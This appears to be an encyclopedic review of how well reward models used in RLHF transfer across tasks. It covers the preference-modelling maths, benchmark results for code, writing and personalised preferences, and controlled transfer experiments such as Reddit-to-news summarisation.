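# How well reward models trained for one task transfer to other tasks when aligning large language models

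## Reward models and what it means for one to transfer

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which write text one small piece, or token, at a time) use reward models in place of human judges because training requires far more judgments than people can give. Most reward models are themselves language models that developers have retrained on a record of human choices. Those choices always concern particular kinds of text, such as summaries of forum posts or solutions to school mathematics problems. A reward model transfers to a new task if it still ranks responses correctly on that task.

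### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The standard way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied an early form of it to text. The procedure starts with a language model that can already attempt the task and then runs in three steps.

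First, people compare responses. Ziegler and colleagues had found that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and released 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all sorts with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

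Second, the developers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the weights until the number tends to come out higher for the responses people chose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

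$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

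Suppose the model scores one summary 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the first summary 82% of the time. If the labeller did pick it, the loss is about 0.20 and training changes the weights only slightly. If the labeller picked the other one, the loss is about 1.70, and its gradient with respect to the two scores is about four and a half times as large.

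Third, the developers train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Humans see few of these responses. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, 60,000 human comparisons stood behind two million scored responses. The quantity the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

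$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$ loses about 0.23 points.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose concerns transfer on a small scale. As training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling the ones people labelled, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this on the summarisation tasks by collecting new labels as the policy changed. Ouyang and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against overoptimisation,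 which means training a policy for a high score until true quality falls.

Reward models can also be used without the third step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting training data and ranking finished outputs as examples. The simplest form of ranking is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

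### What the scores can and cannot tell

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.82, and so do 102.0 and 100.5. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the amount cancels. Training therefore doesn't fix a zero point, and a score of 2.0 for a poem and 0.5 for a sorting program is no evidence that the poem is better. Developers set the zero by convention after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

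On the source task, which supplied the training comparisons, the difference between two responses' scores corresponds to the odds that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1.5, for example, means odds of about 4.5 to 1. Training doesn't establish this link between score differences and odds on a different task, the target. One can still check how the model orders responses to the same prompt, so comparisons across tasks rely on ranking.

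The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a set $S$ of pairs with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, counting a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big).$$

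Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the realistic maximum is well below 100% because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those same labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy. Accuracy in the low seventies can therefore be about as good as the labels allow. Accuracy may also be lower out-of-domain (on the target) than in-domain (on held-out pairs from the source) because the target labels are noisier. The better experiments therefore report a transfer gap, which is the accuracy of a model trained on the target minus that of the source-trained model on the same test pairs.

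A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still choose badly in best-of-N, which selects the top-scoring answer. If one bad answer in sixteen wrongly gets the highest score, best-of-N selects it. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of score differences, which affects reinforcement learning.

### Kinds of reward model

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes numerical scoring as the most widely used pattern. A generative reward model instead writes its reasoning or verdict as text. In the simplest version, a developer gives an ordinary chat model two responses and instructions for judging them, and the model picks one as better.

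An implicit reward model has no separate scoring part at all. Direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, leaves behind a policy whose token probabilities define a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model before training. The expression has the same form as the drift penalty in RLHF. A response scores well if training made it more likely. Razin and colleagues stress how little separates this from a scalar model: both can start from the same language model and use the same data and the same loss, and only the computation of the reward differs.

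Reward models also differ in whether they score the whole answer (outcome reward models) or each reasoning step (process reward models). The argument for process models is that a solution can reach the correct result through an incorrect argument, which Zhong and colleagues note a check of the outcome will miss. However, somebody has to label the steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, find process models in use for mathematics, code, robotics and software agents.

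*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the term "outcome reward model" more narrowly, for models trained on individual answers marked right or wrong rather than on pairs. Such a model outputs a probability of correctness, so its scores do have an absolute meaning on the source task. Answers scored 0.9 should be correct nine times in ten. This may or may not hold on a given target task, and the same is true of the model's ranking of answers.

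### Why specialists exist and why people reuse them

A specialist reward model is trained on a single task, while a general one is trained on preferences from many. Teams train specialists largely because human preferences are expensive to collect, so they usually label only the task they are working on. The summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeller hours. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, so a dataset of that size would cost at least $65,000.

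Some tasks also come with their own checks, such as tests for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem, so the labels for an outcome model take almost no effort to produce. Training one model on a mix of tasks can hurt its performance. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports interference between domains when a single generative reward model trains on several of them together, and its method trains specialist models separately and then merges them.

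Because of the same costs, people reuse what exists. According to Lambert, no open language model had, as of 2026, come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many newcomers therefore use an off-the-shelf reward model, or have another language model label comparisons for less than a cent each. Cheap labels are also hardest to get where developers most need a substitute for human judgment, on tasks such as advice and teaching that have no answer key. AI labelling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an AI judge is itself a generative reward model and somebody still has to check whether its rankings hold on the task at hand. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, AI preference data has low noise and high bias, so its errors tend to run in one direction and won't average out.

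### Prompt shift, response shift and criterion shift

Even datasets built for the same broad purpose, such as helpfulness, may differ in their prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*). It helps to sort differences between tasks by whether they affect the prompts, the responses, or the standard for judging the responses.

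A reward model trained on summaries of forum posts could learn to score brevity highly if its labellers liked short summaries. Suppose a school then used this model to rank a tutoring program's answers to a pupil who asked why dividing by a half doubles a number. The model would rank a one-line answer that says to flip the fraction and multiply above a six-sentence answer that counts the half-apples in three apples. This example is invented, and the real model of Stiennon and colleagues favoured brevity less than human judges did. Among edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

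The prompt has changed from forum posts about dates and landlords to a question about arithmetic. This prompt shift can occur alone, as when someone moves the model from forum posts to news articles but keeps the length and standards of the summaries the same. The responses have changed too, from summaries of a few dozen tokens to tutoring answers that may fill a page with worked steps. Response shift can occur without a new task. It appears whenever a newer language model writes the summaries, and it builds up during RLHF as the policy drifts.

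The standard for judging responses can also change, which is criterion shift. Brevity was a merit in a summary, but in the tutoring answer it leaves the pupil without the explanation. Criterion shift can happen even when the prompts and responses stay the same, for instance if the reader of the summaries is a lawyer who wants all the details. It happened within the InstructGPT project, where Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A change of judges can produce a milder shift. When the same researchers trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

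Under prompt or response shift alone, some single scoring rule would order pairs correctly on both tasks, but the model has failed to learn it. Under criterion shift, the correct order of the same pair can reverse between tasks, so no fixed scoring rule can be right on both, and any remedy has to account for this. A model that orders 80% of pairs correctly by the old criterion will order 20% correctly by a new one that reverses every pair.

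The solution is for the input to indicate which standard applies. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for assuming one universal preference, and they built a test whose prompts convey different preferences, each phrased in several ways. The pupil's question does hint at the standard, since a child who asks why wants an explanation. But the summarisation data contained no pairs in which the prompt changed which response was better, so the model had no examples that could teach it to use the hint.

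## Benchmark results for released reward models

Public leaderboards provide the largest body of evidence on transfer. Researchers collect prompts from several domains, pair good responses with bad ones, run dozens of released reward models on the pairs, and publish each model's score in each domain. If a reward model trained on code does well on the chat pairs, some of what it learned presumably transfers to chat. Any further conclusions depend on how the researchers made the pairs.

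### How the benchmarks work

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collection of existing preference datasets grouped into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on judging creative writing, reports that reward models have reached 95% on RewardBench.

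That figure probably overstates the models' quality. When Zhou and colleagues had three annotators compare a sample of pairs, the annotators agreed with RewardBench's labels on only 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs. Part of a 95% score may therefore reflect the benchmark's own conventions. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on RewardBench and on their new benchmark correlated more weakly for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They take this as a hint that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

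RMB, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, contains more than 18,000 pairs of responses to 49 kinds of request, labeled by GPT-4. It also has a best-of-N test, in which the model must score the preferred response above at least two others, so random guessing succeeds at most a third of the time. Rankings on RMB depend heavily on whether the test measures helpfulness or harmlessness. Of the 19 models tested, Eurus-RM-7b ranked second in pairwise accuracy on helpfulness (81.8%) but tenth on harmlessness (69.3%).

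Zhou and Li describe RM-Bench, also from 2024, as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness against style biases. It covers chat, maths, code and safety, and its answer pairs fall into three splits. The better answer is presented more elaborately in the easy split, both answers share a style in the normal split, and the worse answer is presented more elaborately in the hard split. Random guessing scores 50% on every split. A model that judged only by presentation would also average about 50%, but it would score nearly 100% on the easy split and nearly 0% on the hard one. The gap between a model's easy and hard scores is therefore a rough measure of how much it relies on style.

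RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them questions from real users that nobody had published before. For most prompts the model has to pick one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The six domains also apply different standards:

- Factuality: the good response contains no errors, according to two language models that had to agree.
- Precise instruction following: only the good response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, which a program checks.
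- Maths: only the good response is correct.
- Safety: only the good response complies or refuses as a rubric requires.
- Focus: the bad responses answer a slightly altered question.
- Ties: several answers are equally right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow".

The ties score has two parts. The model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers has to exceed the spread among the right ones. With three right answers and three wrong ones, random scores meet the first condition once in twenty tries. The second condition makes ties one of the few tests in which the size of score differences matters.

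Scores from different test formats can't be compared directly. Zhou and Li tested one reward model on the same set of responses in two formats, and its accuracy was 70% when choosing between two responses and 49% when choosing among four.

### What a domain score can show about transfer

A domain score measures accuracy, not a transfer gap. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model with eight billion parameters (8B), scores 96.5 on RM-Bench's safety pairs and 73.6 on its code pairs. The code pairs may be harder, so the lower score doesn't mean the model learned less about code.

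Comparing two models on the same domain avoids this problem, because both models score the same pairs. But released models usually differ in more than their training task, and leaderboards rarely include a model trained on the target task, which is needed to measure a transfer gap. A good score also may not predict good results when the reward model is used to train a policy.

### Code specialists on RM-Bench

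*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the general Skywork reward model and two reward models specialized for code on RM-Bench. The specialized models are AceCodeRM, from an earlier project, and the paper's own CodeScaler, built mainly for reinforcement learning on programming problems.

| Model | Code | Maths | Chat | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
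| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 72.3 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 82.3 | 54.5 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 73.1 | 74.7 | 74.4 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-V2 4B | 74.4 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 73.6 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 96.5 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 67.0 |
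| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 87.9 | 71.8 |

AceCodeRM-7B scores lower than the 8B Skywork model in every category, including code. The gap is 13.9 points on chat, 9.7 on maths, 6.7 on code and 6.6 on safety. The first three gaps fit the idea that a code specialist loses more as the task gets further from code, but the safety gap does not, because safety has little to do with programming.

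These differences can't be attributed to code-only training, because a weaker starting model could also lower all four scores without any failure of transfer. Zhu and colleagues don't report which model AceCodeRM started from, but it must have been a different one from Skywork's, since AceCodeRM has seven billion parameters and Skywork has eight.

CodeScaler gives a cleaner comparison. To get training data for the reward model, Zhu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a language model using 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests, and sampled eight solutions per problem during training. They paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check the program against the question. Although all the new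 data was code, the 8B reward model's scores rose on chat (80.6 to 83.0) and maths (75.0 to 79.9) as well as on code (73.6 to 76.9). Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgment in general.

The paper's appendix narrows that conclusion considerably, because CodeScaler started as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as a general reward model. The experiment shows that further training on code needn't harm a general model's ability to judge chat, and can even improve it, but not that a reward model trained only on code can judge chat. Zhu and colleagues point out that the smallest version, CodeScaler-1.7B, beats AceCodeRM-32B on RM-Bench overall, by 78.8 to 76.1. But the 1.7B Skywork model was already ahead, at 76.6, before it was trained on any of the new code pairs.

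The table gives some clues about what carried over. Maths improved more than code at every size, with gains of 5.4 points on maths and 1.9 on code for the 4B model. If the new pairs had mainly taught facts about programming, code should have gained the most. The hard split also improved much more than the easy one. The 8B model gained 4.8 points on the hard split and 0.7 on the easy one, while the 1.7B model gained 7.0 on the hard split and lost 1.1 on the easy one.

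More likely, the training reduced the model's reliance on style. Both programs in a pair came from the same language model and probably looked alike, and the tests used to label them ignored presentation. The results for AceCodeRM, which was also trained on labels from tests, fit this explanation. Its easy and hard scores are 17.7 points apart, compared with 24.8 for the 8B Skywork model. CodeScaler still relies on style to some extent, since it tends to overrate long solutions. Giving Skywork the same amount of extra training on pairs from another domain would settle the matter, but Zhu and colleagues didn't run that control.

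### The same code, judged by other standards

RM-Bench treats code as one domain, while *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) divides it by criterion. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages, and one program in each pair is better on one criterion: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Random guessing would score 50%. Some pairs come from existing datasets, and others come from successive versions of code on GitHub. If a programmer changed a file to fix a security hole, for example, the new version counts as the better one for security. Language models removed changes with mixed purposes and wrote a matching prompt for each pair.

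| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM (maths) | 84.76 | 61.73 | 53.29 | 59.24 | 56.21 |
| AceCodeRM-7B (code) | 82.48 | 55.54 | 60.55 | 59.44 | 57.62 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (general) | 87.25 | 64.63 | 71.63 | 75.05 | 74.97 |
| CodeScaler-8B (general, then code) | 87.42 | 61.27 | 72.32 | 73.45 | 73.26 |
| Themis-RM-8B (all five criteria) | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |

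The maths specialist does nearly as well as the general model at telling correct from incorrect code, although it is nine times the size. On security, it scores only six points above chance. Paul and colleagues also report that maths reward models as a group transfer to code only when judging the correctness of algorithmic code. The maths model still works on new prompts and responses when the criterion stays the same, but fails when the criterion changes.

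The code specialist's scores are harder to explain by domain. AceCodeRM-7B was trained on code, and these pairs are all code, yet it scores within three points of the maths model on correctness, readability and security. It scores about six points lower on speed and seven higher on memory use. Its training pairs differed in how many tests the programs passed, so they contained nothing about security or readability. The larger AceCodeRM-32B does even worse, with 49.6% on security and 40.5% on memory use. The memory figure is based on 289 pairs, enough to conclude that the model really is below chance and tends to prefer the program that uses more memory.

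CodeScaler's gains mostly disappear on this benchmark. The 8B version scores 0.2 points higher than its Skywork starting point on correctness, but 1.7 points lower on security and 1.6 lower on readability. The 4B and 1.7B versions score below their starting points even on correctness. The pattern seems similar for two models whose names mark them as code and maths versions of InternLM2-7B-reward, another general model. The code version is half a point better than the original on correctness, but both versions are more than a point worse on average.

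However, Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a judge. CodeScaler-8B scored 75.4% on Python against Skywork's 57.7%, and had similar leads on C++ and Java. This agrees with the results on the hard split of RM-Bench. Training on test results seems to have made CodeScaler less likely to be misled by a program's appearance, without making it much better at judging qualities other than correctness.

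Comparing the Skywork model with Themis-RM-8B gives an estimate of the transfer gap for a general reward model. Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM-8B on more than 350,000 pairs covering the same five criteria, and both models derive from the Qwen3 family of language models. The Skywork model trails by 4.5 points on correctness, 11.0 on readability, 18.4 on security, 19.0 on speed and 20.4 on memory use. These figures are rough because the two training recipes differ and the same pipeline produced Themis-RM's training data and part of the test. Still, it is clear enough that the general model comes close to the target-trained one on correctness and falls well short of it on the other criteria.

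### Transfer between single criteria and single languages

Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their 8B model on a single criterion each. In the table below, each row is a model and each column is a test. The diagonal shows each model's result on the criterion it was trained on.

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.31 | 58.76 | 70.11 | 62.34 | 75.58 |
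| Speed | 74.91 | 82.67 | 66.48 | 60.23 | 69.32 |
| Memory | 69.97 | 67.79 | 83.74 | 56.31 | 68.72 |
| Readability | 76.56 | 60.19 | 70.61 | 71.11 | 67.71 |
| Security | 78.67 | 60.09 | 73.12 | 58.77 | 87.32 |

The transfer gap for each off-diagonal entry is the diagonal entry in its column minus that entry. The correctness model, for instance, scores 58.76% on speed and the speed model scores 82.67%, a gap of 23.9 points. The twenty gaps average 15.7 points, and the smallest is 8.8. Every off-diagonal score is above 50%, so the criteria overlap. For example, a commit that makes a program more secure often also makes it more correct.

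The gaps average 14.5 points from correctness to the other four criteria and 15.3 points in the opposite direction. This 0.8-point difference barely supports the claim by Paul and colleagues that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse.

The full model, trained on all the criteria at once, beats each of the five models trained on a single criterion on that model's own criterion, by as much as 15 points on readability, though it also had more data. Most training pairs came with an instruction saying which criterion applied, but a version without these instructions still reached 87.9% on average, against 89.8% with them. No fixed scoring rule can satisfy two criteria that disagree, so probably either the prompts themselves usually indicated the criterion or the criteria rarely disagreed about the same pair.

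Changing the programming language is a milder test, because the criteria stay the same and only the prompts and responses look different. Paul and colleagues trained one model only on Python and another only on Java, using 50,000 pairs for each. On Java pairs, the Python model scored 73.5% and the Java model 87.9%, a gap of 14.4 points. On Python pairs, the Java model scored 81.4% and the Python model 86.0%, a gap of only 4.6 points. The Python model did well on JavaScript and Ruby, which, like Python, check data types while a program runs. The Java model did better on C, C# and C++, which, like Java, check them beforehand. A specialized model can therefore score much lower on unfamiliar-looking responses even when the criteria stay the same, and the size of the drop depends on the direction of transfer.

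### When the judge can't see what people saw

A reward model may also rank responses badly because it lacks information that the human judges had. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people gave two anonymous language models the same programming request, such as a website, game or diagram, then ran both programs and voted for the better result. They made a benchmark called BigCodeReward from about 4,700 of these votes. The model being tested chooses between the first response, the second and a tie, so random guessing gives about 33%.

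Zhuo and colleagues tested general language models as judges rather than purpose-trained reward models, so their results are not direct evidence about specialized reward models. The judges' agreement with human votes depended on the input they received. Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with the human votes 58.7% of the time when it had only the code, and 66.2% when it also had the programs' output, including screenshots. The improvement was largest for diagrams, where the program's purpose is to produce an image, rising from 56.4% to 76.5%. For InternVL3-78B, adding the output reduced agreement from 57.3% to 46.8%.

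A scalar reward model that reads only source code would face the same limit as the judges without screenshots, so low accuracy on such votes wouldn't necessarily mean that its scoring rule had failed to transfer.

### Creative writing

Short stories, unlike code and maths problems, mostly don't have right answers. *Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts meant to differ only in matters of taste. Language models wrote the texts, a filter removed those with serious errors, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Pairs were included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

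Four scalar reward models, including the maths specialist AceMath-7B and two general Skywork models, averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a text, reached 81.8%. *Beyond Correctness* presents this as evidence that subjective preferences call for explicit reasoning.

The gap between those two numbers overstates the contrast, because the first is an average over four models and two languages, while the second is the best model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average over all three in both languages is about 64.6%. The scalar RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, matching the 14B generative model, and that score is far too high on 1,200 pairs to be due to chance. One generative model did very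 well, but the paper's data are not enough to tell whether that is due to its reasoning or its training data.

Results from Themis make it even less likely that generative models have a general advantage. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative model, averages 82.1 on RewardBench 2 but gets only 27.9% on the code pairs of Themis, far below chance. Paul and colleagues attribute the low score to the coarse scale of scores that a model writes as text. Such a model probably gives both responses in many pairs the same score, and these ties count as errors.

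There are also reasons to be cautious about the writing data. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so AceMath-7B's 18.2% is most likely two pairs out of eleven. *Beyond Correctness* nevertheless emphasizes differences between genres, such as the gap between that score and the model's 61.5% on Chinese role-play. The English results for AceMath-7B and the 27B Skywork model are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The lengths of the chosen English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the texts must have been only loosely matched for length.

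Reward models with high scores on RewardBench can be close to useless for judging creative writing. This is a large criterion shift, from finding errors to judging taste. The transfer gap remains unknown because nobody in the study trained a reward model on similar pairs of creative writing to see how accurate it could be.

### Different users, same question

WritingPreferenceBench still assumes that each pair has a single correct order, unlike Zhou and Li's RMGAP. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The answers differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a version of the question that the answer fit better than the other three did. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", a prompt for a precise legal definition goes with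 a terse, formal answer, and a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a long, chatty one. With two paraphrases of each prompt, the total is 13,164.

Each answer is right for only one of the four versions of the question. A reward model that ignored the prompt would give an answer the same score for every version, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. Any accuracy above these levels has to come from using the prompt.

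Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy among 24 models, at 69.97%, and picked the right answer out of four 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that ranked all four answers at once, was about as accurate, at 69.77% and 49.27%. But it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork. Implicit reward models did poorly. A Tulu 3 model trained with direct preference optimisation scored 55.4% on pairs, while a scalar reward model with the same backbone scored 62.7%.

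On a scale where 50% accuracy means no adjustment to what a prompt asks for and 100% means perfect adjustment, even the best of these reward models gets only about 40% of the way. Real users might be harder to satisfy than this test suggests, because the language models that wrote the prompts saw all four answers and were told to single one out, whereas people often don't state their preferences. However, some of the pairs may be hard for anyone to judge, and Zhou and Li don't report human accuracy on the task.

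### What else differs between the models

In nearly every comparison between released models so far, the models differ in several ways at once, which makes differences in their scores hard to explain. The starting model alone can matter more than the training data. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with different starting models and two preference datasets. On maths, models built on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 beat models ten times larger built on Llama 3.1, and neither dataset had a clear advantage. Someone who saw only the scores might have attributed the Qwen-based models' lead to better maths data.

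The same pattern appears in two released Skywork models of the same series and size. On precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.3 and the version built on Qwen3-8B scores 50.0. This 16.3-point gap is larger than the 13.9-point gap between AceCodeRM-7B and Skywork on chat.

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, Skywork's preference data helped most with focus and safety, and the Tulu project's data helped most with factuality. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either alone, for every starting model. But the combined dataset was larger as well as more varied, so this isn't clean evidence that variety helps.

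Models may also have already seen the test material. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap, but they note that most other benchmarks, including RM-Bench, reuse prompts that were already public. Paul and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for drawing their code pairs from a few old and simple collections. Zhu and colleagues made sure that CodeScaler's training problems didn't overlap with LiveCodeBench, one of their tests of programming ability, but report no such check for RM-Bench. Overlap with RM-Bench could explain some of the gain on code, but it is a less likely explanation for the gain on chat, since the new training data contained no chat.

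Separating these influences requires experiments that change only the source of the pairs and keep the starting model and the number of pairs fixed. Among the results above, only those for Paul and colleagues' Python and Java models clearly come from such experiments.

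## Experiments that train on one preference dataset and test on others

In a controlled transfer experiment, researchers train copies of one language model with the same recipe, each on a different preference dataset, then test every copy on every dataset. The results form a grid like the one for Paul and colleagues' single-criterion code models. Unlike a leaderboard, the grid keeps the starting model fixed and includes a model trained on each target dataset, so researchers can read the transfer gap directly from it.

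The number of training pairs is harder to control. Datasets differ in size, and researchers often use all the data they have, so a reward model may transfer badly just because its training dataset is small.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In an early test in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues took the reward model they had trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A language model trained on news had written these summaries, which were about 300 characters long, roughly twice as long as those the Reddit-trained policies wrote for news articles. So both the prompts and the responses changed, while the standard for a good summary stayed much the same.

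The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, and labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. On Reddit pairs, the figures were 69.7% and 70.8%. Relative to human agreement, the model did not do measurably worse on news than on Reddit, although the labellers' figure for news has a standard error of 4.3 points.

Summary length accounts for some of this success. A rule that always picks the longer summary agreed with labellers on 56.9% of the Reddit pairs and 62.4% of the news pairs, so the reward model's lead over the rule shrank from 12.8 points on Reddit to 4.1 on news. The paper also reports how often the model and the rule agreed. A rough estimate from that rate is that when the model scored the shorter summary higher, it was right about 66% of the time on Reddit and 56% on news. Some of this drop is expected, because labellers preferred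 the shorter summary less often on news. Still, it suggests that the model's skill transferred less well than its overall agreement with labellers implies.

A reward model trained on news might well have beaten the 66.9% agreement between two labellers, since the combined vote of several labellers matched a single labeller on 74.5% of the news pairs. Stiennon and colleagues didn't train one, so the transfer gap in this experiment is unknown. For their smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the main text gives 62.4% on news and the detailed results give 64.8%. The 62.4% is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the length rule's score.

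In *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022) trained a reward model on about 3,000 comparisons of summaries from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. They then used it unchanged to train a summariser for SAMSum, a collection of messenger chats. The summariser's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 53.12 to 53.76. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the gain is small and ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on only 55% of the news pairs in the OpenAI study.

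### Early tests across criteria and tasks

Many later experiments use a dataset from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two.

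Anthropic's researchers also tested their reward model on comparisons from an earlier project on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where it scored 86%. In each of its three most confident errors, it rated a polished but misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance. The researchers themselves had written the misleading reply in the worst case, and they note that the training data contained only replies by language models. If that explains the error, it is a case of response shift, with the task and the criterion unchanged.

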